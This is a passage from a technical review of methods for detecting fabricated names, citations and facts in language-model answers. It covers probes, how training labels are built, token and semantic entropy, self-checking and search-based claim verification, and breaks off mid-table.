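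Vicentino also tried to use the signal for calibration, so that the model would respond when it had the answer and decline when it didn't. Changing the single best feature had no effect. Switching off 200 features had a large effect, 4 to 8 standard deviations from the results for randomly chosen sets of features. When another AI model judged the answers about known entities, the share that were incorrect had risen from 62% to 77%, and the share that were correct had fallen from 8% to zero.

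The intervention made the model invent more, although the statistical test alone looked like a success. The starting figure of 8% is very low for entities the model supposedly knows, which suggests that the questions were hard or the judge strict, and the changes may differ in size in ordinary use. The result is still a reason not to assume that adjusting a feature will control a model's honesty. This is much less of a problem for detection, because a detector only has to read the signal, not change the model's activations.

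### Familiar, real and true are different properties

We can't expect a recognition signal to measure whether an entity exists. The signal depends on the model's training text, and a real person who rarely appears there may be as unfamiliar to the model as an invented one.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a direct test on four Polish language models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The test used 42 famous, 42 obscure real and 42 invented names for each of four categories, which were athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Two simple measures of how widely activity spreads within a layer separated famous names from invented ones with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00. They separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, with AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00.

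The second result shows that the measures don't merely react to odd-looking made-up names. It also means that the signal tracks fame, or something close to it. A detector that relied on this signal alone would flag many real but little-known people, cases and papers. Specialists would probably see the most false alarms, because they often ask about obscure things.

Separating correct from incorrect answers about the famous names was much harder. A trained probe reached an AUC of 0.93, while the two simple measures did no better than the model's uncertainty about its first token. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar gap in Gemma. When the model didn't decline, the best separate feature they found for distinguishing correct from wrong answers had an AUC of only 0.73. That feature was active on text about unknown or undisclosed things, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

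Even a probe that predicts errors may rely on features of the question rather than the model's knowledge. If most of the hard questions mention a recent year, for instance, the probe can predict errors from the year alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, controlled for this by comparing each probe with classifiers that received only features of the question, such as its wording and subject. On a set of 784 questions, a probe on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best of these classifiers. For Gemma 2 2B, the advantage was 16.3 points. When the task was to predict whether Qwen's answer would be correct, the advantage was about 3 points or less, which is within the noise.

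The result varies by model. On two other sets of questions, Kazei's probe for Llama 3.2 3B predicted correctness 21 to 25 points better than the question alone did. Kazei notes that the Llama 3 models went through a training stage designed to make them decline questions they would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. That stage may have strengthened the signal, though the comparison can't establish this. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so a developer would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

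Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, offer an explanation for why errors about familiar entities are so hard to detect. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which the researchers count as correct, but it can also lead the model to say that Obama was born there. In both cases the model is recalling a strong association, so its activations look much the same. When the model guesses that an unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it has no association to recall, and its activations look different.

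To test this, Cheang and colleagues gave two open models 12,293 questions built from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A large change meant the answer depended on an association with the subject. In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 wrong answers (16%) depended on such an association. Existing detection methods separated these answers from correct ones with AUCs of about 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other wrong answers.

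The mix of errors depends on how popular the subject is, measured by Wikipedia page views. Among the most popular subjects, 14% of answers were errors based on an association, which are hard to detect, and 34% were other errors. The hard-to-detect kind therefore made up about three in ten errors for the most popular subjects, but almost none for the least popular. A test set full of obscure people will make a detector look better than it would be for users who mostly ask about well-known ones.

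These results limit the argument from recognition but don't defeat it. The signal is strong for invented names and for guesses about unfamiliar subjects, but weak for misused entities that the model strongly associates with the subject. Probes trained directly on labelled fabrications may detect more than familiarity. Obeso and colleagues found that theirs performed about equally well across types of entity, including dates. This would be surprising if the probes reacted only to unfamiliar names, because a year such as 1974 is familiar.

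### Relational errors and the Delaware brief

The error in "Obama was born in Chicago" is hard to detect, but an annotator can still mark "Chicago" as the false entity. The main objection to scoring entities is that even a perfect entity detector would miss relational errors, in which no name, date or number is wrong.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the harm such errors did in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. In January 2026 the defendants complained to the court that the plaintiffs' brief quoted words no judge had written and credited cases with rules they don't contain. A day later the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with a generative AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a corrected version. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer insisted, correctly,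 that the cited authorities were real. The court issued its opinion on sanctions on 13 November 2026.

A quotation is easy to check because the words are either in the decision or they aren't. If the same falsehood is paraphrased, somebody has to read the whole decision to refute it. A search for each case name in the corrected brief would have found a real case every time.

Counting misused entities as fabricated helps with some errors of this type, such as the one about Mapp, where the right case name would correct the sentence. But if no court has ever held what a brief attributes to a case, changing the case name won't correct the sentence, because the error is in the description of the law. More than one lawyer has made this kind of error. Brinsa also reports a US Justice Department investigation into one of the department's own prosecutors, whose AI-assisted filing contained both fabricated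 quotations and misstated holdings.

Obeso and colleagues partly address this problem, since their labelling system can mark a longer phrase when an error doesn't fit inside a name. In one model's answers, the median span was 5 tokens long and 90% of spans had no more than 13. Some of the longer spans were whole statements, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". Their probes sometimes detected this kind of error too. In an answer about a legal case, for example, both the labels and the probe flagged the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego".

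The span lengths are good evidence that most of the spans the system labelled were short and specific. They only roughly indicate how many labels cover relational statements, because a full journal reference can also be long. Obeso and colleagues print a random sample of 50 spans, four of which contain a verb and read as statements. The sample is small and mixes correct and fabricated spans.

More importantly, the lengths describe only the errors that the system marked. If it overlooked a false statement about a real case, that statement has no span in the data, so we can't calculate from these figures what share of relational errors the system caught. A probe trained on the labels would also have learned to treat the overlooked statements as acceptable text.

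The objection is weaker when false statements come with false details, as they often do. For example, a detector that flagged the invented quotations in the original Delaware brief would have given a reader reason to open the cases and discover the false propositions too. The corrected brief no longer had those quotations to prompt a check. Models that invent fewer names may create the same difficulty on a larger scale, since relational errors would probably make up more of their remaining errors.

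The objection still fully applies to false descriptions of real cases. A lawyer can use an entity detector to decide which citations to look up first, but the absence of a flag is not evidence that a real case supports the point. Claim-checking software can look for such errors once the answer is complete, when a delay of a minute matters less, but until it is reliable, somebody still has to read the case.

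## Labelling entities to train and test a detector

Before training a probe, a developer needs a large number of answers with the false entities marked. Marking them by hand is slow, because a long answer can contain dozens of entities and each may need its own search. Obeso and colleagues instead had a language model with web search label other models' answers. Several later projects have reused or revised their procedure. Mistakes in the labels affect both the detectors trained on them and those detectors' scores.

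### Prompts that draw out specifics

The procedure starts from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for long factual answers. The answers were often vague, which left little to check, so Obeso and colleagues wrote LongFact++, a set about ten times as large. It has four kinds of prompt:

- **Topics.** Claude Sonnet generated 1,000 narrow subjects, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, and then 20 questions about each.
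- **Biographies.** 500 prompts ask about notable people.
- **Citations.** About 1,000 prompts ask for references throughout the answer.
- **Legal cases.** 500 prompts ask for the facts behind well-known decisions on Wikipedia's list of landmark US cases.

Each LongFact++ prompt ends with a request for as many names, numbers, dates and places as possible. The researchers collected one answer per prompt from each model they studied, with 8,000 from each of two Llama models and 2,000 from each of three others. LongFact++ contains only prompts, so a developer with a new model has to generate and label answers or use labelled answers from another model.

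Asking for detail makes labelling more efficient because every answer has plenty to check. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) note in *Features as Rewards* that their own use of these prompts also pushes the model to make specific claims where it might otherwise have hedged. The share of fabricated entities is therefore probably higher than in ordinary conversations.

Obeso and colleagues also removed explicit refusals from the biography answers, and they chose famous legal cases because models often refused to discuss lesser-known ones. A refusal contains no entities, so it is of little use for training a detector. But the questions a model refuses often concern subjects it has learned little about. Leaving them out means the training data has few obscure court cases, which lawyers looking for a precedent often need.

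### Extracting and judging the entities

Claude 4 Sonnet receives the prompt and the answer, lists the entities, searches the web and labels each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Software then searches the answer for the exact text of each listed entity and discards any it can't find. This step is needed because the labelling model can hallucinate too. In an example from Obeso and colleagues, a label disputes the size of Accel Partners' investment in Facebook, although the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. The text search doesn't check whether the labels are right.

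The instructions require the model to mark the shortest possible span, such as "Sarah Chen" rather than "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT". If the name is real and only the university is wrong, labelling the longer span as fabricated would train the detector to treat the name as false too. Short spans can be ambiguous because "1971", for example, may occur three times in one answer, so the model has to list entities in the order they appear.

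An entity must also be used correctly in its sentence, so Mapp v. Ohio, which is misused in the made-up reply, should get "Not Supported" even though the case exists. But the model is instructed to look for clear inventions and ignore small technicalities, so a date that is one day off might pass.

The most debatable choice is to count "Insufficient Information" as fabricated. It makes sense because an invented reference usually doesn't appear on the web, so a search finds nothing rather than a page that contradicts it. Treating unconfirmed entities as correct would train a detector to accept many of the fabrications it is supposed to catch. However, real entities with little presence on the web also get labelled as fabricated.

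Whether unconfirmed entities count as fabricated affects many labels. Prasad and colleagues labelled about 5 million entities in answers to the LongFact++ prompts from Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. They found 65.5% supported, 22.9% not supported and 11.6% with insufficient information, a category that also includes entities whose two separate checks disagreed. Under Obeso and colleagues' rule, the last two groups would both count as fabricated, for a total of 34.5%. Prasad and colleagues train their probe to detect only the "not supported" group. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which reuses the released LongFact++ labels, also counts only that group. Two detectors trained on the same labelled answers may therefore have learned different definitions of fabrication.

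A related experiment suggests that counting missing evidence as falsehood can produce many false alarms. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, labelled 900 short answers by hand and had language models label them too, using a brief reference answer. When told to flag anything the reference didn't support, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 381 of the 499 correct answers. When told to flag only contradictions and false specifics, it wrongly flagged 76, but the number of bad answers it missed rose from 4 to 47. A stronger model didn't guarantee better labels, since the smaller GPT-5-mini made fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 under the first prompt. The same bias toward false alarms affects LongFact++, but it is probably much smaller there because a web search finds far more than a brief reference answer contains.

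### What the audits found

In one of several checks on their labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person who couldn't see the labels look up 50 randomly chosen entities. The person agreed with the model on 84% of them. With so few entities, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%.

Some of the disagreements may be the person's mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 trained annotators compared sentences with long documents. Individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. People do much better with verified answers in front of them. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators who had such answers reached kappa scores of 0.94 to 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Much of the difficulty seems to be in finding and reading the evidence.

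Checking existing labels can't reveal fabrications that the labelling model never listed, so the researchers planted errors to measure how many the labelling procedure would find. They had a language model reword Wikipedia passages as conversation, then had a model insert wrong dates, misattributed quotations and false numbers at recorded places. The procedure found 729 of the 904 planted errors (80.6%) in the 100 resulting texts.

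The procedure correctly labelled all 729 planted errors that overlapped a span it extracted. It missed the other 175 because it had not extracted them as entities. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unchanged text. Obeso and colleagues warn that both results may be too favourable, because facts from Wikipedia are easier to verify than the things models typically invent.

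Finally, they relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model. One probe's AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 against the new labels, and the other's rose from 0.933 to 0.941. The choice between these two labelling models evidently matters little, but the comparison doesn't measure how often either is wrong.

### Error rates in a batch of 1,000 entities

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 entities are really fabricated. A base rate of 20% is plausible for answers to LongFact++ prompts, given that Prasad and colleagues found 22.9% not supported. If the procedure makes errors at the rates in the audit, and lists every correct entity, the labels come out like this:

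| | Labelled fabricated | Labelled correct | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really fabricated | 161 | 0 | 39 | 200 |
| Really correct | 126 | 674 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 287 | 674 | 39 | 1,000 |

Almost all of the "correct" labels are right, but only 161 of the 287 "fabricated" labels (56%) are. Across all 961 labelled entities, 87% of the labels are right, which is close to the 84% in the human check. A high overall agreement rate can therefore hide a large share of mistakes among the "fabricated" labels, which matter most.

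"Fabricated" labels become less reliable as models improve, because fabrications become rarer. In 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates between about 1% and 10% for its models on LongFact prompts without web access. At a base rate of 2%, the same procedure applied to 1,000 entities would find 16 of the 20 fabricated ones and wrongly flag 155 correct ones, so only 9% of its "fabricated" labels would be right. A procedure that labels entities well enough for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model may therefore be nearly useless for a recent frontier model.

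In training, a probe learns not to flag the 39 unlabelled fabrications, like any other unlabelled text. Obeso and colleagues reduce this effect by giving tokens inside labelled spans ten times the weight of other tokens. The 39 are also excluded from testing, which scores only labelled entities. A reported recall of 70% therefore means that the probe caught 70% of the fabrications the labelling procedure found, not 70% of all the fabrications in the answers.

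The 126 false labels would also limit a perfect detector to an AUC of about 0.78 in this batch, because it would rank the wrongly flagged entities no higher than other correct ones. Yet the best probes score about 0.90 against LongFact++ labels. Those labels may be better than the audit suggests, the base rate may be well above 20%, or the probes may have partly learned which real entities the labelling model can't confirm.

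### Other ways to produce the labels

Since extraction was the weak point, an obvious improvement is to separate it from checking. Prasad and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro list every checkable item, with instructions to include too many rather than too few. It then checked the items in batches of ten, twice each, with web search. This produced about 65 entities per answer, compared with a median of 13 or 14 in the LongFact++ labels that *Max-pooling Network Revisited* used. The answers come from different models and may be longer, so extraction explains only part of the gap. *HART* (2026) starts with LongFact++ text that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has labelled using web search, then has human annotators refine the labels.

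*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, which uses four labelling models instead of one. It was built for mathematics and code, where the errors are faulty steps rather than false names, and it uses no web search. Each model goes through the text several times and marks passages as wrong. TokenHD turns these marks into a score for every token, so a token that only some of the models marked gets a label between 0 and 1.

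The models often reworded the passages they were supposed to copy, and only 64% of the marked passages matched the original text. TokenHD has one of the four models, OpenAI's o4-mini, try up to three times to restore the exact wording of the rest, which raises the match rate to 98%. The four models also differ in quality, so Min and colleagues learned a weight for each by comparing its marks with labels from stronger models. This raised the combined labels' F1 score, which balances precision against recall, from 60 to 78 out of 100. The stronger models' finished labels serve as the test set, and human raters gave them about 4.6 out of 5.

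Some of this would carry over to entities, particularly the repair step and the use of several models. But TokenHD also throws out an example if its final answer is wrong and none of the models has found an error. Entities lack this check because it depends on the known final answer of a mathematics problem.

PsiloQA, a dataset in 14 languages, builds its questions from Wikipedia passages, so the evidence for checking answers is available from the start. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions and reference answers from the passages. Then 24 other models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer and marked the words that conflicted with them. Filters removed refusals and subjective or incomplete questions.

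The labels are cheap because GPT-4o doesn't need to search. Labelling about 70,000 answers cost an estimated $535, less than a cent each. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, an older dataset, cost about $3,000 for roughly 5,900 answers, or about 50 cents each. They describe their method as more than 17 times cheaper, but by these figures it is about 6 times cheaper in total and 66 times cheaper per answer.

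The labels are cheap, but they cover a narrower task. Every question can be answered from a Wikipedia passage, and most of the answers contain a single short error. To test the labels, three people marked errors in 100 English answers. The overlap between two people's marks averaged 77%, measured as the number of characters both marked divided by the number either marked. GPT-4o's overlap with the three people's combined marks was 71%, so it did nearly as well as another person would have. Nobody did the same check for the other 13 languages, and GPT-4o is probably less reliable in some of them.

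| Dataset | Text | Who labels | Evidence | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact++ labels | Long factual answers | Claude 4 Sonnet | Web search | 84% agreement with one person on 50 entities |
| TokenHD | Mathematics and code | Four models | The models' own reasoning | About 4.6 out of 5 from human raters, for the test labels |
| PsiloQA | Short answers in 14 languages | GPT-4o | A Wikipedia passage | 71% overlap with three people on 100 English answers |
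| RAGTruth (questions) | Answers from supplied documents | Two people | The documents | 79% agreement between the two on spans |

Human labels remain the best check on automatic ones, but human-labelled datasets are small. HalluEntity, the one whose task is closest to that of LongFact++, contains 157 biographies, all from one ChatGPT model. Mu-SHROOM, which covers 14 languages, has 1,902 labelled test answers.

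The datasets also differ greatly in how much of their text is false. In the test sets Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) put together for *External Observers May See More Clearly*, hallucinated tokens made up 59% of one PsiloQA set, 29% of another with answers from a different model, and under 6% of a RAGTruth set. A detector's precision on one of these sets is a very poor predictor of its precision on another.

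### When one model judges another

All the automatic methods use language models to find the errors of language models. If both models have learned the same popular misconception from their training text, the labelling model may accept the error as correct. Web search partly remedies this by bringing in outside evidence, but the LongFact++ instructions also let the labelling model rely on what it recalls confidently.

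Using the same model to label the training and test sets also rewards a detector for copying that model's mistakes. LongFact++ has this weakness, since Claude 4 Sonnet labelled both sets. The probes scored higher against Claude Opus 4's labels than against Sonnet's, which suggests they hadn't mainly learned Sonnet's peculiarities. But both models come from Anthropic and could easily make the same mistakes. PsiloQA relies even more heavily on one model, because GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers as well as the labels.

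Min and colleagues used four cheaper models to label the training data, and GPT-5 and o3 to label the test data. This saves money and makes the test fairer, although two of the four cheaper models also come from OpenAI. The human check wasn't fully independent either, because the raters had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safest test set is one that people have labelled from primary sources without seeing any model's labels. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking automatic labels against a small set of human labels before relying on them, and making sure that the people and the model apply the same definition.

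### Obscure entities and facts that change

Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out in a large training set, but mistakes about obscure entities don't, because they consistently label real entities as fabricated. A village doctor, an unreported court decision or a paper in a small journal may be real even if a search finds nothing. If the labels repeatedly mark such entities as fabricated, a detector will learn to treat obscurity as a sign of fabrication. A probe can learn this easily because a model's activations already separate famous names from little-known ones.

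The audit with planted errors can't measure this bias, since everything in it came from Wikipedia. A developer could leave unconfirmed entities out of the training data, which would lose some that the model did invent, or have a person look them up in legal databases and library catalogues. Looking them up is slow but would be worthwhile for a test set, particularly in law or medicine.

Labels also go out of date. Obeso and colleagues print a random sample of 50 entities that includes "Over 2,500 citations", "over 50 patents" and "since 2013", all of which depend on when somebody checks. A statement about who currently runs a company can become false after it is labelled correct, and a detector that rightly flags it would then be marked wrong. A later search may also find an invented reference that other people have copied into their own papers, and label it "Supported".

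The LongFact++ labels include a short note on each verdict, but the output format has no field for the date of the check or the address of the source. Recording both would let later users recheck the entities most likely to have changed.

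## Detecting fabrications without the model's activations

A company that builds on another firm's chat model usually can't read the model's activations. It receives the text of each answer and, from some providers, the probabilities of the tokens. It can use these to estimate how uncertain the model was about a name. It can also check the name against outside evidence, such as a search engine, a court database or a document the user supplied. Finding and reading outside evidence takes longer than estimating uncertainty, but the evidence is more reliable where it exists, because a model can assign high probability to a false name.

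### Token entropy and perplexity

The cheapest signals are the probabilities that the model computes anyway. For the token at position *i* in an answer *t* to a question *q*, *entropy* measures how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary, and *perplexity* measures how unlikely the chosen token was:

Hᵢ = −Σ p(v | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) log p(v | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

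PPLᵢ = 1 / p(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

To score an entity, Obeso and colleagues take the highest value among the tokens in its span:

H(span) = max Hᵢ and PPL(span) = max PPLᵢ, over all positions i in the span

Suppose that after "Gideon v." the model puts 98% of the probability on the beginning of "Wainwright" and 2% on one alternative. The entropy is about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the perplexity of the likely token is 1.02. If the model instead puts 2% on each of 50 surnames after "Tarrant v.", the entropy is 3.91 nats and the perplexity is 50, whichever surname it picks. Both measures easily separate the two cases.

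Entropy and perplexity do much worse on real long answers. On Llama 3.3 70B's answers to LongFact prompts, both measures had an AUC of about 0.71 and found 30% of the fabricated entities at a false positive rate of 10%. On its answers to medical questions, the AUC was about 0.65. The AUC was higher on short trivia answers, at 0.84 for entropy and 0.81 for perplexity, but that test was easier because it kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

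One reason for the poor results is that a correct name can have many equally good alternatives. If a biography says that an actress appeared "in films such as", any of her films could come next, so each title has a fairly low probability even though all of them would be true. An invented name may also look uncertain only the first time it appears, because once the model has produced "Tarrant v. Ellsmoor", it can copy the name in later sentences with high probability. Taking the maximum over tokens probably adds another distortion, since a long journal reference has more tokens than a year and so more chances of a high score.

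### Five uncertainty scores on HalluEntity

Several researchers have tried to correct token probabilities for such effects. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, compared five scores on HalluEntity, their set of 157 ChatGPT biographies. It contains 18,785 labelled entities, of which 15% are false. Besides likelihood (equivalent to perplexity for a single token) and entropy, they tested three scores that use more context:

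- **Claim-conditioned probability (CCP)** compares the chosen word only with alternatives that would change the meaning, so synonyms don't count as uncertainty.
- **SAR** gives more weight to a token if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence.
- **Focus** scores only keywords such as names, nouns and numbers, adjusts for how rare each word is, and raises a word's score if the model's attention links it to earlier suspicious words.

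With Llama 3 8B computing the probabilities, and each score at the threshold that gave its best F1, the results were:

| Score | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| CCP | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| SAR | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Since 15% of the entities are false, flagging every entity would give a precision of 15% and a recall of 100%. CCP had exactly this result, and likelihood and entropy are only slightly more precise. Focus did best with all 17 models that Yeh and colleagues tried, but more than 60% of its flags were wrong.

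Focus's lead also comes partly from easy cases. HalluEntity divides almost the whole text into entities, including ordinary words and phrases that are rarely false, and Focus does not flag most of these. It is much less selective with names. In a biography of the actress Taral Hicks, it marked "American" and "A Bronx Tale" as suspicious, although both were correct. The published version of the study, *HalluEntity* (2025), attributes such false alarms to the film-list problem, where several titles could correctly come next.

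SAR has the opposite problem and misses many false names. If a sentence mentions "Santa Cruz", removing only "Santa" or only "Cruz" barely changes its meaning by SAR's measure, so each half gets little weight. Likelihood also errs systematically, tending to assign the most uncertainty to the first few words of a sentence, where only 9% of the words were false, and the least towards the end, where 36% were.

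Using a larger model usually raised AUC by less than 0.01. The exception was Gemma 2 with Focus, where the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUC 0.12 higher than the 9-billion-parameter one. All five scores did badly on biographies in which fewer than 10% of the entities were false, where the best F1 was about 0.2. This is discouraging for detecting fabrications in newer models that fabricate less often.

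The test may understate how well token probabilities detect fabrications. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, but the probabilities came from 17 other models. The scores measure how improbable the text is under another model, not how uncertain ChatGPT was when writing it. This may be part of why entropy scored 0.57 here and above 0.70 in the LongFact test, where the model's own probabilities were available. The two tests also define entities differently, which could also explain some of the gap.

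### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning, so different wordings of the same answer count as one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers to each question, and a second model groups two answers together only if each implies the other. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to the same group as answers to "What is the capital of France?" If the provider reveals token probabilities, the software can use them to weight the groups, but counting the answers in each group works about as well.

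Suppose a user asks for a legal precedent, and ten samples name four different cases in groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Then

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.28 nats

If nine samples name one case and the tenth names another, the entropy falls to

H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33 nats

The maximum entropy for ten samples is ln 10, about 2.30, when every answer is different. If all ten answers are Tarrant v. Ellsmoor, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten were the right case.

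Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They try to detect only what they call confabulations, false answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and they exclude errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which is calculated from the exact wording. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with at most 70 billion parameters, and they answered in single sentences.

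Mistakes in the grouping can also cause false alarms. When asked for the launch date of a satellite television service, one model sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The second model treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer looked uncertain.

Long answers need an extra step. If the model rewrites a sentence of a biography, the new sentence may be about the person's family instead of their career, and that difference isn't evidence of whether either sentence is true. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a model break the biography into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the software measures how well these answers agree with each other and with the claim. In a test on 150 claims about 21 people, this worked better than asking the model whether a claim was true.

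Obeso and colleagues used a shortcut for computing semantic entropy that fits entities more directly. The model generates ten continuations for each entity, starting just before it and running for up to twice its length, and GPT-4.1 judges whether each pair of continuations means the same thing. Each entity therefore needs 45 comparisons, or 90 if GPT-4.1 judges each direction separately. The AUC on LongFact answers was 0.71 to 0.72, no better than perplexity. For the larger model, however, semantic entropy found 39% of the fabrications at a false positive rate of 10%, while perplexity found 30%. The shortcut keeps the model on the same sentence, but the model can still name a different film that is equally correct.

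### When the model repeats the same error

How much the blind spot matters depends on how often models repeat a false answer. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one set of questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that, in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeats with the same meaning are wrong. On questions like those, zero entropy would be very weak evidence that an answer is true.

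*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, 2026) reports a much larger problem. Across seven sets of questions, 39% to 99% of the hallucinated cases, depending on the set, had all their samples in one group. The 99% came from summaries of invented financial texts, whose similar names and nearby figures resemble the conditions that produce misused entities. On GPT-5.4's answers, standard semantic entropy had AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.62 across the seven sets.

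The grouping method may explain part of this result. Pawar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if their embeddings, lists of numbers representing their meaning, were similar enough. Two summaries that differ only in one company name or one digit can easily pass this test. On GPT-5.4's financial summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49, while a graded measure that kept the small differences between samples scored 0.75. GPT-5.4's samples evidently varied in ways that the grouping hid. But the graded measure scored only 0.47 on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries, so finer grouping doesn't always solve the problem.

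Token probabilities can sometimes help detect hallucinations when the samples agree. Pawar and colleagues combined the average token entropy across ten samples with the variation in the samples' average log-probability. When all the samples fell into one group, this score was typically higher for hallucinations than for correct answers on six of the seven sets. Yet between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations scored below the median correct answer, depending on the set. Signals from the model's output are unlikely to catch these hallucinations, which were both repeated and confident.

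The best approach in the study was a small classifier that uses both kinds of signal. It came first or tied for first in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs labelled answers from the kind of task it will be used on. Most of the tests had no more than 200 questions, and the leading method's confidence interval overlapped with a competitor's on every set.

Disagreement between samples isn't always a sign of error either. One question asked how many people sit on a jury in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Companies can compute token entropy only if their model provider reveals enough token probabilities. GPT-5.4's API returned the probability of only one candidate for each token, which isn't enough.

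### Comparing answers and asking the model

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) also uses repeated samples, but it scores the answer the user received instead of the question. The model writes several new answers, and the software compares each sentence of the original with all the new ones. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes comparisons that use similarity of wording, automatically generated questions, or simple word counts. A later version asks a language model directly whether each new answer supports the sentence. If only one of ten new answers about defendants' rights mentions Tarrant v. Ellsmoor, the sentence citing the case gets a high hallucination score.

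This method is convenient for long answers because one set of new answers can be used to check every sentence. But like semantic entropy, it can miss an error that the model repeats, and it can penalise a true detail that the new answers leave out.

*SelfCheckGPT* also tested replacing the new answers sampled from the model with the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article on the same subject. The versions that directly judged whether the evidence supported a sentence improved considerably, but two of the cruder versions did about as well or better with the model's own samples. Better evidence apparently helps only if the method can compare it properly with the sentence.

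*FactSelfCheck* (2025) compares individual facts instead of sentences. On one dataset, its best version scored 48.5 out of 100 for average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, while SelfCheckGPT scored 46.9. The improvement is small, but scores for individual facts help users locate the problem more precisely.

A simpler method is to ask the model whether it has just made something up. Obeso and colleagues quoted a sentence from the model's answer back to it and asked whether the sentence contained a hallucination, yes or no. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B reached AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. The test used only sentences whose labelled entities were all correct or all fabricated. Sentences that mix the two are common in practice and might be even harder to classify.

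Asking about a whole sentence worked better than asking about a single entity. Fine-tuning the models on thousands of labelled examples of the same question helped only slightly, so poor wording probably doesn't explain the result. The larger model did much better than the smaller one, and Farquhar and colleagues saw a similar improvement with size for a related method. Today's strongest models may well do better than these two Llama models from 2024, but a model that has learned a false fact will still tend to confirm it when asked.

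### Checking claims with a search engine

To catch errors that a model repeats with confidence, a detector needs evidence from outside the model. Most current software for checking long answers descends from *FActScore* (2023), which breaks an answer into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, becomes a statement about the date and another about the place. The software compares each statement with a chosen source, in the original tests Wikipedia. A model's score is the average share of supported facts over the answers it gives:

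FActScore = average of (supported facts ÷ all facts in the answer), over questions the model answers

A sentence that gives a person's date and place of birth scores 50% if the date is right and the place is wrong. The score measures only precision, so a model can improve it by declining more often or by writing fewer facts. It also depends on the source, since a true statement that Wikipedia omits counts as unsupported.

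The human labels came from biographies of 183 people written by three models. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, a language model split the biographies into facts, and annotators then corrected the list and checked each fact. HalluEntity's labels are based on the set from one of these models, so it contains only biographies.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) checks answers against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. As *PASS-FC* (2025) explains, a language model splits the answer into statements that make sense on their own, drops those that aren't relevant to the question, and checks the rest through repeated searches, where it can use the results of each search to write the next query.

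*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) compared the cost and accuracy of the two methods:

| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
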